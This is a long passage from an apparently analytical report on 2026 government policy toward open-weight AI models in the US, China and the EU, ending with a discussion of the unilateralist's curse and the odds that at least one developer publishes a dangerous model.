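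None of this gave companies such as OpenAI or Google much reason to publish the weights of their best models. They already had large amounts of computing power, and the plan left the choice of open or closed release "fundamentally up to the developer". OpenAI published gpt-oss thirteen days after the plan came out, but it had promised an open-weight model in March, so the plan can't have prompted the decision.

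Semafor's *Trump's AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that some administration officials already worried that China was benefiting from knowledge Americans shared. The plan called for testing Chinese models for censorship and Communist Party talking points.

The next major White House technology strategy, published in August 2026, listed 15 critical technology areas and 12 subfields of AI. Its 24 pages did not mention open-weight models, according to *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026). This is weak evidence that the White House had changed its mind about open weights, because it described the lists as incomplete and was still due to publish a separate plan for AI.

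### The June 2026 executive order

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order on testing powerful models. He had postponed a signing ceremony less than two weeks earlier because he feared that a similar policy would weaken America's technological lead, according to *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, Associated Press, 2026). A draft from May would have given the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some industry officials wanted 14 days, and the signed order allowed 30, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

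Under *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to decide how good at hacking a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". A developer can ask whether a model it is still building qualifies. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and can work with officials to choose those partners.

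Participation is voluntary. Trump ruled out using this part of the order to create a mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. "Publication" would naturally include posting weights, though the order never mentions weights. The law firm Ropes & Gray (2026) called the arrangement voluntary in form but stressed how much machinery it created, including the classified tests. Ramkumar (2026) reported in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review* that industry executives thought skipping the review would be risky, especially if a safety problem emerged later.

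As written, the order applied equally to hosted and open-weight models, because it covered models based on how well they could hack. An open-weight developer could have complied by releasing in stages, as Z.AI did with GLM-5.3, and giving the government access first. But a company that wanted to publish its weights on launch day, as Amazon later did with Ergo, would have had to wait.

The order's definition would also have excluded a model that could help someone make a pathogen but was poor at hacking, whether or not its weights were public.

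### The action against Anthropic

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its Fable and Mythos models. The directive led the company to switch Fable 5 off for everyone. It restricted who could use hosted models, and it didn't come from the voluntary testing process, which officials had not yet designed.

*Anthropic's Fable fiasco leaves the door open for open-source AI* (Gordon, 2026) reports that the restriction covered people outside the United States and foreigners inside it, including those on Anthropic's own staff. Paul Triolo, a consultant, told Gordon that no government had previously ordered a developer to restrict a particular model by nationality. Five Democratic senators later complained about the process and its strategic effect (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *August 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

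It is unclear whether the order increased demand for open weights. Z.AI's shares rose by more than 30% on the following Monday, and the company said publicly that frontier intelligence should not be "subject to withdrawal". But Z.AI had also just released GLM-5.2, which could explain much of the rise. In Gordon's figures for the week of the order, the four most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many developers' models, all came from Chinese companies. However, Anthropic learned of the order only on that Friday, so most of the week's use probably came before it. The Chinese models were also far cheaper. DeepSeek charged $3.48 per million output tokens for V4 Pro, while Anthropic charged $50 for Fable 5.

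Analysts expected more governments and companies to consider models that Washington could not shut off. That is plausible, but some customers had other options. Japan suggested it might turn to OpenAI, another American company with hosted models. The order, which the government lifted after 18 days, probably increased interest in open weights, but there is little evidence that it caused many customers to switch.

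The action may matter more for what it implies about a planned release. A company that publishes weights on the internet can't keep them from foreign nationals. If the Commerce Department gave the same instruction to an American company about to publish, the company would have to cancel the release to comply. Courts might not uphold such an order, but a developer with a very capable model now has to consider that it could receive one.

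### The dispute over Kimi K3

In July, the White House accused Moonshot AI of breaking American rules to build Kimi K3. Moonshot had already launched the model in hosted form but had not yet published the weights. The United States bars the sale of Nvidia's GB300 chips to Chinese companies. Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, wrote on X that Moonshot had bought servers containing these chips and had used such chips in Thailand, "likely to train its AI models". He also alleged that Moonshot had distilled Anthropic's Fable model (Stan, 2026, *White House*).

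The word "likely" shows that the link between the chips and K3 is an inference. The distillation claim is also hard to assess from outside. The public could use Fable 5 for about three days in June and about two weeks in July before K3 launched, which left very little time for it to influence the main training of such a large model. Moonshot could still have used Fable's answers in the last stages of training, and it could also have distilled older Claude models.

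Both allegations are about how Moonshot built K3. If true, they would justify penalties against the company whether or not it published the weights, but they wouldn't show that an American who downloads K3 puts anyone at risk.

Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) listed several responses that the administration had considered at various times, one of them in 2025.

| Option | What it would do | What it would miss |
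|---|---|---|
| Executive order on hosting | Let US companies host Chinese models only if they guarantee security and accept liability for breaches | People who run a copy on their own machines |
| Entity List | Require a licence for US access to the developer's technology | Copies that people have already downloaded |
| Supply-chain restrictions | Keep the models out of certain products or systems | Uses outside those products or systems |
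| Official advisory | Discourage people from using the models | Anyone who ignores the advice |

The hosting order would have affected businesses most, because few own enough hardware to run K3. It would also have discouraged cloud companies from offering K3 even if the model was safe, since they would be liable for breaches. Moonshot could have kept publishing weights from China even if it were on the Entity List.

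Supporters of restrictions argued that Chinese developers were profiting from restricted chips and American research, and that companies using their models were taking a security risk. Opponents replied that a ban would take useful models away from American businesses and defenders. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, urged the United States to embrace Chinese AI. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that he met Trump, the treasury secretary and the commerce secretary in late July. Nvidia had a commercial interest, and the meetings don't show that he changed the decision.

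Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the best open-source models were largely Chinese. He thought the administration was more afraid of a few closed American companies dominating AI than of Chinese competition. If he is right, the administration showed restraint more to keep American customers from depending on two or three suppliers than because it trusted Chinese models.

In early August the government had not yet decided whether to restrict open-weight models. By October it had not banned Kimi K3 or other Chinese open-weight models from general use. Mozilla reported that it had considered a ban on publishing weights and decided against it. Officials have not published their reasons, but the difficulty of withdrawing downloaded files and the lobbying for open models may have contributed.

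### The August testing framework

The June order gave officials 60 days to design the voluntary testing process. They presented it to AI companies on 4 August. The White House has not released the text, so the description below comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them.

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers a model only if it is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses a national security risk. Officials did not clearly define the last two conditions. The government can review a covered model for 30 days before release, during which the developer must keep the model in a high-security environment, limit employees' access and record who uses it. The framework excludes open models and states that the government does not intend to restrict them after release.

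News organisations disagreed about which models the exemption covers. Ramkumar wrote that it covers open models from American companies, as did Hess (2026) in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review*. Lau and colleagues wrote that it also covers Chinese models and applies however capable a model is. The disagreement has little practical effect, because a Chinese company would be unlikely to submit a model to a voluntary American review, and an American company can publish weights without a review on either reading.

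Exempting open-weight models from the framework's pre-release testing is odd on safety grounds. The government can still act after a hosted model launches, as it did with Fable 5, but not after a developer releases weights, so testing beforehand is more valuable for open-weight models.

The best defence of exempting open models is that they did not yet match the top American products, as Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) noted in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models*. If every dangerous ability appears first in a hosted model, the government will learn about it by testing that model. But this warning helps only if officials use the time before an open-weight model catches up, and the defence fails if an open-weight model takes the lead.

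Officials told companies at the same meeting that they might extend the framework to open models, according to Mitchell. Nine days later WIRED reported that they almost certainly would. 凤凰网科技's *消息称白宫态度转变拟扩大AI监管，开放模型也将被纳入* (2026), a Chinese summary of that report, says that under the plan an open model would need testing once it matched Anthropic's Mythos-class models or OpenAI's GPT-5.6. A White House official expected the change within a few months.

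This condition would be better than the one in the August framework because it compares a model with a fixed level of ability, while the "state of the art" keeps advancing. By 2027 an open-weight model as capable as Mythos might be well behind the frontier, but it would still be just as good at hacking.

It is unclear whether officials have made the change. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework's text was still secret on 10 September. A coalition of left- and right-wing groups wanted it published. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the preview had mostly left out open-source developers. A small company may therefore not know whether its next model would qualify.

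### What members of Congress have proposed

On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees published a report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. The report's examples included Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). Companies chose the models because they were cheap, effective and easy to adapt. The chairs considered the use of these models a security risk and warned that replacing them later would take years.

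Their report, which has no legal force, recommended banning Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. If Congress or the administration adopted the ban, contractors that wanted to run a model on their own machines would need an American or allied one. This would give companies such as Amazon, Nvidia and Reflection a larger market for open weights without requiring them to publish anything.

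Other proposals would regulate the models themselves. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared three in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December. Anthropic had also circulated its own draft bill, which The Next Web described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026).

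| Proposal | Relevant terms | Likely effect on a developer that publishes weights |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Rep. Lori Trahan) | Power to block dangerous models, but no binding federal safety standards | Hard to predict which test results would stop a release |
| MONITOR Act (Sen. Adam Schiff) | Approval before the release of an advanced model | Strongest check, because it comes before publication |
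| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for a model's unintended actions | Depends on who is liable for altered copies |
| Anthropic's draft | Government must show a court an imminent catastrophic risk to block a model | Weak check unless officials know of the release well in advance |

The last column is an inference from the general terms, and an exemption for open weights would change it. For open weights, when each power applies matters more than how strong it is.

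Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator would have good reason to demand more evidence for weights than for a hosted service, because it could reconsider its approval of a service if something went wrong but could not recall published weights. A careful regulator would want tests like OpenAI's malicious fine-tuning of gpt-oss. Companies with weaker evidence might sell access instead of applying to publish weights.

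The liability terms in the SAFE AI Act could make developers more or less likely to publish weights, depending on who is liable. Suppose someone downloads a model, removes its safeguards and uses it as an agent that damages a hospital's computers. If the original developer is liable, publishing weights exposes it to claims over copies it cannot control, which was the fear behind much of the opposition to California's SB 1047. If whoever altered or ran the model is liable, the developer might face fewer claims by publishing weights than by hosting the model itself.

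Safety advocates criticised Anthropic's draft as weaker than the main bill in Congress. The draft's court test would be easier to defend for hosted models, because a judge can still order a company to withdraw them after launch. For open weights, officials would have to find the danger, prove it was imminent and win an order before the company uploaded the files. Anthropic publishes no weights, so this weakness would not affect its own releases.

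### When government policy favours release

The August exemption lets a developer avoid the wait for a government review by publishing a model's weights, but the developer may lose customers who will only buy models that the government has tested. For example, if a hypothetical model would earn $50 million a month for ten months, a developer that hosted it and waited 30 days for the review would lose about $50 million. Publishing the weights would avoid that loss, but if a fifth of customers would only buy tested models, the developer would lose $10 million a month, or $100 million in total.

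These figures are invented, but companies and officials have both raised the problem. Fortune (2026) reported that the exemption could help companies trying to catch up, but could also push customers towards "government-approved" closed models. According to the WIRED report that 凤凰网科技 summarised, some officials feared that leaving open models out would discourage American companies from making them, and thought a 30-day test might also slow those companies down. An optional test would suit a developer best if it could use the test to reassure customers without having to wait for the result.

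Government control of hosted models can also make weights more attractive. In July the administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026). A customer with its own copy of a model doesn't have to worry about losing that permission. Challengers such as Amazon can therefore offer something the leaders don't, but this gives the leaders little reason to publish models that earn them far more as hosted services.

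A general ban on Chinese models would create a gap in the market that American open-weight models could fill, but it could also discourage American developers from releasing them. In the earlier example, Birch lost little by publishing because its customers could already download equally good models. If a ban removed those alternatives, Birch could charge more for hosted access and would have a stronger reason to withhold its weights. The House chairs' narrower proposal would probably do more to encourage American releases, since it would create demand for models that contractors can run themselves and leave competition elsewhere intact.

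The government's two aims conflict most when an American open-weight model gets good enough to replace a Chinese one. To win customers from Kimi K3.1 Pro, an American model has to be excellent at writing software, and that skill overlaps with hacking, which the NSA tests for. If officials hold American developers back while Chinese companies keep publishing their weights, customers will have a reason to use the Chinese models. But encouraging American companies to match those models may make a dangerous ability widely available sooner.

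This conflict was easy to avoid in 2025, when the open models that the government wanted to promote were well behind the frontier. It is harder now that American companies publish models as strong as Ergo. Ergo may still fall below the level at which officials planned to require a review, but a somewhat stronger successor might reach it. Amazon would then need to know whether the exemption still applied before it posted the weights.

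## How China and other governments shape open releases

Chinese companies make most of the strongest open-weight models. China's government could stop them from publishing the weights, but so far it has not. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, an article in The Strategist, notes that official support for openness is older than today's language models. The five-year plan of 2021 encouraged institutions to publish their code because officials thought this sped up technical progress. In October 2026 the government proposed export rules that would make companies apply for a licence before openly releasing some advanced AI technology.

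### Why Beijing has favoured open models

In its plans, the Chinese government says it supports open models because it wants other countries to adopt Chinese AI and Chinese industry to use AI widely. Analysts also cite national reputation and a shortage of chips, but they mostly infer these motives from China's circumstances.

Open weights have helped Chinese models spread abroad. *Beyond DeepSeek* (Meinhardt, Nong et al., 2025) reports that Chinese developers accounted for 17.1% of downloads from Hugging Face in the year to August 2025, slightly more than American developers at 15.8%. In September 2025, 63% of the new modified models on the site were based on Chinese ones. The share of modified models is better evidence of real use than the share of downloads, since somebody had to work on each modified model.

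In July 2026, 29 countries became founding members of the Shanghai-based World AI Cooperation Organization, which is meant to help developing countries catch up in AI. Cheung and Wang (2026), in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models*, compare it with the development bank that China set up a decade earlier, except that it mainly offers access to models. They also quote a Chinese law professor, Zhang Huibin, who expects countries that adopt the models to also accept Chinese technical standards. This is one academic's hope, though official documents do promise to strengthen AI in poorer countries.

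China's State Council set targets in its "AI+" initiative of August 2025 for using AI in science, industry and public services. A factory can adapt a free model to its own machines without paying for a licence. In *Two Loops*, a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress, Luong (2026) argues that data from Chinese factories and robots will then improve later models, giving China an advantage that American chip controls can't affect. This feedback is partly a forecast. A factory that runs its own copy of a model sends the developer no data unless it chooses to.

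Webster (2026), who studies Chinese technology policy at Stanford, suggests in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that people who build on Chinese models may think better of China, and that cheap, capable models challenge the expensive ones sold by American companies. Z.AI has a narrower version of the same motive. Its head of product said the company had to publish weights to enter the American market because Americans would not accept a Chinese company's API.

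China has much less computing power than the United States. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, reportedly told investors in May that it had only 5% as much. Luong cites an estimate that the four largest American technology companies spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while China's main cloud companies spent less than $40 billion, though Bank of America put the Chinese figure as high as $98 billion. When a Chinese company publishes its weights, foreign customers can run the model on chips the company could not have bought. Chinese chipmakers can also tune their products to the model, which matters because, by Liang's account, it takes four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia.

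Cheung and Wang describe official support for open weights as a deliberate response to this shortage. Luong leaves open whether China prefers openness or has only adopted it out of necessity. The shortage clearly motivates companies such as Moonshot AI, but there is less evidence that it motivates officials.

Cheung and Wang add a security reason. Government offices, banks and the army need the weights to run a model offline on secret data, and once they have the weights, no supplier can cut them off.

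Some of these benefits depend on foreigners having the weights too.

| Benefit to China | Basis | Would it survive if only Chinese users got the weights? |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption abroad | Official plans, download figures | No |
| Industrial use at home | Official plans | Yes |
| Reputation | Analysts' inference | Mostly not |
| Relief from the chip shortage | Spending figures; the link to policy is inferred | Only for customers in China |
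| Offline use by the state, banks and army | Analysts' inference, statements by Chinese scholars | Yes |

A rule that kept the strongest weights inside China would therefore lose most of the foreign benefits of open release while keeping the domestic ones. It would also be hard to enforce because weights can leak, as those of Meta's first LLaMA model did.

### The July talks and Xi's speech

In early July 2026, Reuters reported that Chinese officials had spent the past month discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most advanced models, citing three unnamed people familiar with the talks (*Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models*, The Straits Times, 2026). The Commerce Ministry led the meetings, and the state planning agency and companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI attended.

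Two of the sources said the limits under discussion covered both closed models and more open ones. The limits might apply only to future models, and it was unclear when or whether they would take effect. One source said officials had also considered making the theft or leaking of AI technology an offence under the national security law. Officials were deeply worried that the United States might use Claude Mythos against China.

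Ten days later, on 17 July, President Xi Jinping spoke at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, the day after Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3. The Wire China's *Can China Keep Its AI Open* (2026) quotes Xi urging delegates to seize a "rare, historic opportunity to encourage open-source". Many commentators concluded that he had settled the matter in favour of open weights.

Webster thinks they misread Xi. Xi offered four views on AI. He favoured openness in the first, but in the second he called for greater awareness of risk and for AI to be secure and controllable. He ended by asking for better measures against loss of control. Xi has described development and security as depending on each other since 2014, and China's main regulation on generative AI requires the state to give them equal emphasis. Officials accept that the two aims can conflict, but insist on both. The phrase "open source and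 openness" dates from a 2017 plan, written before today's open-weight models existed.

On this reading, the July talks and the speech are consistent. Officials were encouraging open releases while still working out when they would have to limit them.

Webster also infers that officials must have found the risk of releasing DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable, because the government could have stopped the releases. That is probably right for K3, which was famous for eleven days before its weights came out. It is less certain for the other two, which the government may have allowed because nobody senior had looked at them.

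No known pause in Chinese releases has been confirmed to result from government action. Alibaba withheld several Qwen models in the spring, before the reported talks began. Webster attributes its decision to withhold the best Qwen3.6 model to business, because Alibaba needs customers for its large cloud service. Cheung and Wang cite Chinese press reports of an argument inside Alibaba in January, in which engineers wanted to publish everything and managers cared more about API revenue. Z.AI said it held back GLM-5.3 to finish safety tests. Both companies had attended the talks, and each published the weights of a flagship model in August.

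### The October draft export rules

On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to the list of technologies whose export is banned or requires a licence. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) describes the highest-ranking models as a main target.

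China's draft export controls would ban the export of AI systems that generate and mutate malicious code. They would also ban exporting the core technology of models trained on the most sensitive national data, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). AI that helps people find flaws in software would need an export licence.

The form of release matters a good deal for technology that needs a licence. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson explained the differences on the day the draft came out.

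| How foreigners get the model | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| API, website or app | Not covered |
| Small version running on the user's own device | Not covered |
| Installation on computers abroad | Licence needed; automatic in lower-risk cases, such as the developer's own overseas cloud |
| Open-source release | Automatic licence, granted more or less on filing |
| Technology already published | Not covered |

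American officials took the opposite approach in August, when they exempted open models from testing. The Chinese approach makes more sense for safety, but an automatic licence is closer to a notification than to a review. The spokesperson said that the government wanted to encourage open source, and the draft is much milder than the limits officials had discussed in July.

Officials could still apply the draft strictly without changing its wording. The ministry's examples of banned and restricted technology both involve hacking, and a general model that is very good at programming can usually do some of each. If officials decided that such a model contained the banned technology for generating malicious code, it would presumably not qualify for an automatic licence. The spokesperson did not explain how officials would classify a model like Kimi K3.

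Companies already have to register before exporting anything on the draft list, and must judge for themselves whether their technology is on it. They must state on the form who will receive the technology and in which country, which is hard to do for a file that anyone may download.

A social media account linked to China's state broadcaster wrote on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights" (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*). Neither company immediately confirmed this. If the post is accurate, officials expect companies to register open releases, but they approved the first two quickly.

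Kimi K3.1 Pro was a better test, because Moonshot AI published its weights in November, while the registration rule was in force. The wait between the model's launch and the release of its weights was only a day longer than for K3, before the rule existed. Whether or not the company registered, the rule does not seem to have slowed it down.

Public comments on the draft closed on 15 November. It is unclear whether the ministries have since adopted a final list.

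### What a stricter Chinese limit could look like

Several Chinese scholars want the rules to depend on what a model can do. At a meeting held by the Supreme People's Court in May, Chen Bing of Nankai University proposed three tiers:

- For basic, general-purpose technology, the developer would only have to file a notice.
- Frontier technology would need a security assessment and would be subject to real export controls.
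- Core technology that affects national security would in principle stay closed, or would be opened only to a limited group.

Another scholar, Huang Li, suggests a list of models that developers may not publish. It would include any model whose weights could help someone find flaws in computer systems or work out how to make a biological or chemical weapon. Read literally, the condition about computer flaws would already bar the release of most of the best coding models.

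No Chinese law contains these tiers yet, but by late July the broadcaster's account was explaining the idea to the general public. The October draft resembles Chen's first tier applied to nearly everything. Officials could create the second tier just by replacing the automatic licence with an assessment for the strongest models. That would also delay releases. A two-month assessment would have kept the K3.1 Pro weights private into late December, a long delay when open models trail the frontier by about three months.

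Webster doubts that officials would act out of fear of dissidents using open models, because anyone who used one to organise protests would still have to reach people through closely watched Chinese platforms.

A serious cyberattack is more plausible. American and British government testers rated the hacking ability of the best Chinese models well below that of the best American ones, but found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop attacks. Mark Witzke of the University of California San Diego, interviewed for *China weighs open-weight AI's security risks against national tech innovation strategy* (Shen, 2026), thinks China may find open models too dangerous to release as they approach the level of Mythos. Webster is less sure that ability alone would decide whether models are released. Hostile states can already break into many Chinese systems, and a criminal group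 would still need skilled people and a lot of computing power to use such a model well. An engineer at Z.AI similarly told Cheung and Wang that most people couldn't run the largest models on a scale that would threaten China.

These reassurances will weaken as models need less help from skilled people and become cheaper to run. An attacker can also rent computers by the hour.

A demonstration that a model could help create a new pathogen might also change officials' minds, but they could require developers to filter training data or strengthen refusals instead of banning open releases. The earlier evidence on safeguards suggests that people could remove these protections, leaving dangerous models in circulation.

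Officials may also feel able to wait because American companies are ahead and will probably meet new dangers first. In August, Webster estimated the American lead at roughly six months. By late October, K3.1 Pro ranked second on one widely used index. If a Chinese model took the lead, officials could no longer rely on learning from American accidents.

A general ban on publishing weights looks unlikely in the next year, because China would lose most of what it gains abroad and the government has just proposed making open releases easy. A security assessment for a few of the strongest models is much more plausible, especially after a serious incident. Some companies might also choose to stop publishing. The Strategist reports that employees of the same company can disagree about openness, and that Moonshot's researchers favoured it.

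### How the European Union treats open models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, permits developers to publish weights. A developer that releases a general-purpose model under a free and open licence doesn't have to prepare technical documents for regulators or for companies that build on the model, but it must still respect copyright and publish a summary of its training data.

A model with "systemic risk" loses this exemption. The Act presumes that a model poses such risk if its developer trained it with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations, though the developer can try to show otherwise. The developer must then test the model, including with simulated attacks, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. These duties apply to any company that puts such a model on the EU market, including Chinese companies. Luong puts Alibaba's Qwen3-Max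 at 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, so a leading Chinese model was already above this threshold in 2025.

The threshold is based on computing rather than measured danger, so a developer that needs less computing to reach the same ability can stay below it.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can meet these duties. Signatories agree to decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable and not to release a model above it. Their safeguards have to withstand attempts to defeat them, such as fine-tuning attacks. The code also suggests releasing a model in stages and withholding the weights at first. For a dangerous open-weight model, the code has much the same effect as Meta's framework, because a developer that relies on refusals has to show that they survive retraining, which nobody has yet done at the frontier.

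The code's rules on theft are less strict. Signatories don't have to meet its security standard for a model that is less capable than one whose weights are already public. This is sensible, since a thief could download the better model, but each strong open release therefore lowers the protection required for every weaker model.

Mistral, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, while Meta refused. None of the leading Chinese developers was among the original signatories, though they can comply with the Act in other ways.

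The Act also lets the European Commission order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. For open weights, the Commission would have to use this power before release, but the Act doesn't require developers to get approval first. European law therefore gives a careful company good reasons to withhold a dangerous model's weights, but the company makes the initial decision.

### Mistral, Apertus and other national models

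The French company Mistral became known for open models in 2023 but kept its most capable model, the first Mistral Large, closed as a commercial product in 2024. It released the weights of its top model again with Mistral Large 3 in December 2025, and released those of Large 4 in autumn 2026.

Mistral's commercial reasons resemble those of the other challengers. It sells to European companies and governments that want to run AI on their own machines and dislike depending on American suppliers. Publishing weights makes its promise of independence believable, because customers can keep using the model if Mistral fails or changes its terms. Mistral has never had the world's best model, which would have let it charge for access instead.

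Meinhardt and colleagues listed the 25 open models that users rated highest in December 2025. Mistral Large 3 was the only European model and ranked near the top, but it scored 40 on an index of harder tests, compared with 66 for the best Chinese model on the list.

Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025 as a public resource, with its training data and code as well as its weights. They wanted a model that researchers could inspect in full and that could handle more than a thousand languages, including Swiss German and Romansh. Taxpayers had funded the work and the developers had no hosting revenue to protect, so withholding the weights would have defeated its purpose as a public resource.

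Apertus is also far from the frontier. The larger version has 70 billion parameters, and the team trained it on 15 trillion tokens. A standard rule of thumb (six operations per parameter per token) gives about 6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, which is below the EU's threshold. Luong's figure for xAI's Grok 4, a leading model of the same year, is about 80 times as large.

The United Arab Emirates has more money to spend. Just Security counts the country's Falcon models among the best-known open models, and for a time in 2023 the largest was one of the strongest anyone could download. The country is now building very large data centres, but it depends on American chips and needs US permission to import them, so the US government would have some influence over its progress.

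Mistral is the most likely of the three to produce a model near the frontier, but it is very unlikely to lead in the next two years. It raised €1.7 billion in September 2025, about what the four biggest American technology companies together spent on AI every two days that year. Clever engineering can close some of this gap, as DeepSeek showed, but Mistral would be competing with Chinese companies that are just as good at saving money and have more computing power.

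A government can get a much better national model by starting from another developer's open weights. Singapore's AI programme built a recent model on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Cheung and Wang. A well-funded national team could add local languages and laws to Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro and have a model only months behind the best, for a small fraction of the cost of training one from scratch. But the team would depend on Moonshot to publish the next version and on Chinese officials to allow it. If the releases stopped, the older weights would still work, but the country would have to turn to American developers such as Amazon and Nvidia for newer ones.

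## Whether one willing releaser is enough

Several developers already publish the weights of their best models, so another release at the level of today's open-weight models is close to certain. A release is harder to predict for a future model that most developers would think too dangerous to publish. If even one developer that can build it disagrees and publishes the weights, everyone will be able to download them.

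Suppose that N developers can build such a model, and that each publishes the weights with probability p, regardless of what the others do. The probability that all of them withhold is (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>, so the probability that at least one publishes is 1 − (1 − p)<sup>N</sup>. With ten developers and a 10% chance for each, this is about 65%.

| Chance that each developer publishes | 3 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
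|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 5% | 10% |
| 10% | 27% | 41% | 65% |
| 30% | 66% | 83% | 97% |

To keep the overall chance at about 10%, each of ten developers would have to be 99% certain to withhold.

Developers differ in how willing they are to release weights, and an average doesn't show this. If nine developers each have a 1% chance of publishing their weights and a tenth has a 90% chance, the average is about 10%, but the chance of at least one release is 91%. A forecaster therefore learns more from studying the most willing developer than a typical one. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) predicted that some developers would release models without safeguards, and that some countries would allow it even if others did not.

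### The unilateralist's curse

Developers would publish harmful models too often even if all of them cared only about the common good. In *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain that when several parties can each take an action alone, and each judges its value with some error, the most optimistic one acts. One of their examples is the release of rabbits in Australia. Many people could have introduced them, and in 1859 a landowner named Thomas Austin did, reportedly saying that a few rabbits "could do little harm". Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

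In the mathematical version, a release has a true value V\*, which is negative if it would do more harm than good. Each party's estimate is V\* plus a random error, and the party publishes if its estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the chance that an error is no larger than x, each party publishes with probability p = 1 − F(−V\*). The earlier formula then gives the chance that at least one party publishes.

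If a harmful release has a true value of −1, and parties' errors in estimating that value follow a bell curve with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 1, a party publishes only when its error is above +1, which happens 16% of the time. The chance that at least one party publishes is 1 − 0.84<sup>5</sup>, or 58%, with five parties and 82% with ten.

None of the five parties is biased, and the average of their estimates would usually be close to the truth. But the highest estimate decides the outcome, and it is on average about 1.16 too high, which is enough to make a true value of −1 look slightly positive.

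The curse is weaker when publishing would be an obvious mistake. If the true value is −2, at least one of five parties publishes only 11% of the time. But if their errors are twice as large, the chance rises to 58%. Developers' tests for dangerous abilities are still imprecise, so their errors about a new model could well be large.

### Remedies and objections

Bostrom and colleagues propose that parties in this position hold back enough to cancel the bias, and describe three ways to do so.

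The parties could share their evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But this can be slow, and people often still disagree afterwards. Sometimes the evidence is too dangerous to share.

Each party could instead ask what the release would be worth if its own estimate were the highest. Sensible bidders at an auction do something similar when they bid less than they think an item is worth. In a version of the model where the true values of possible releases also follow a bell curve around zero, the best policy for two parties is for each to publish only if its estimate is above 0.54. For four parties, the threshold is about 1.

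The parties could instead defer to a law, a majority vote or their best guess at how a vote would go. Even letting the tallest person decide would remove the bias, though few people would accept that rule. The table shows the results of several rules with five parties and the same errors as before.

| Rule | Harmful release (true value −1) goes ahead | Beneficial release (true value +1) goes ahead |
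|---|---|---|
| Each party acts on its own estimate | 58% | More than 99% |
| Each party acts only if its estimate is above 1 | 11% | 97% |
| One party decides for everyone | 16% | 84% |
| Majority vote | 3% | 97% |

A majority vote works best here, and scientists have done something similar. In 1974 American microbiologists agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference the following February. AI developers have made no comparable agreement about open weights.

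A vote among AI developers might not favour restraint, since at least seven of the thirteen leading ones already publish their best models. It would also exclude everyone else affected by the release, and any company that had decided not to build such a model. Bostrom and colleagues raise both problems in general terms. They also ask whether a party should get a vote if it plans to go ahead whatever the result.

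The main objection to their proposal is that people who defied the majority have often been right. Bostrom and colleagues accept that history may not support a general rule of conformity, citing Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. They reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies may have discouraged independent action so strongly that the curse partly corrected for it.

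*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, a forum post, argues that in most areas the benefits of acting alone far outweigh the drawbacks, and that a general rule of conformity would slow progress. It accepts that weapons technology calls for particular caution but says people already understand the dangers there. That is less plausible for a new AI model, because even its developer may not know all its dangerous abilities at release.

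Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, thinks existing institutions often deal with the curse. A researcher who finds a promising but possibly harmful drug can safely pass it on, because later trials exist to catch side effects. He thinks the curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated fields and new technologies, and gives future AI as an example of all three. His worry applies well to publishing weights, because there is no later stage to catch harms.

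Too many safeguards can cause the opposite mistake. If any one of five regulators could veto a release, and each made the same kind of errors, they would block a beneficial release 58% of the time.

### Where the model fits AI badly

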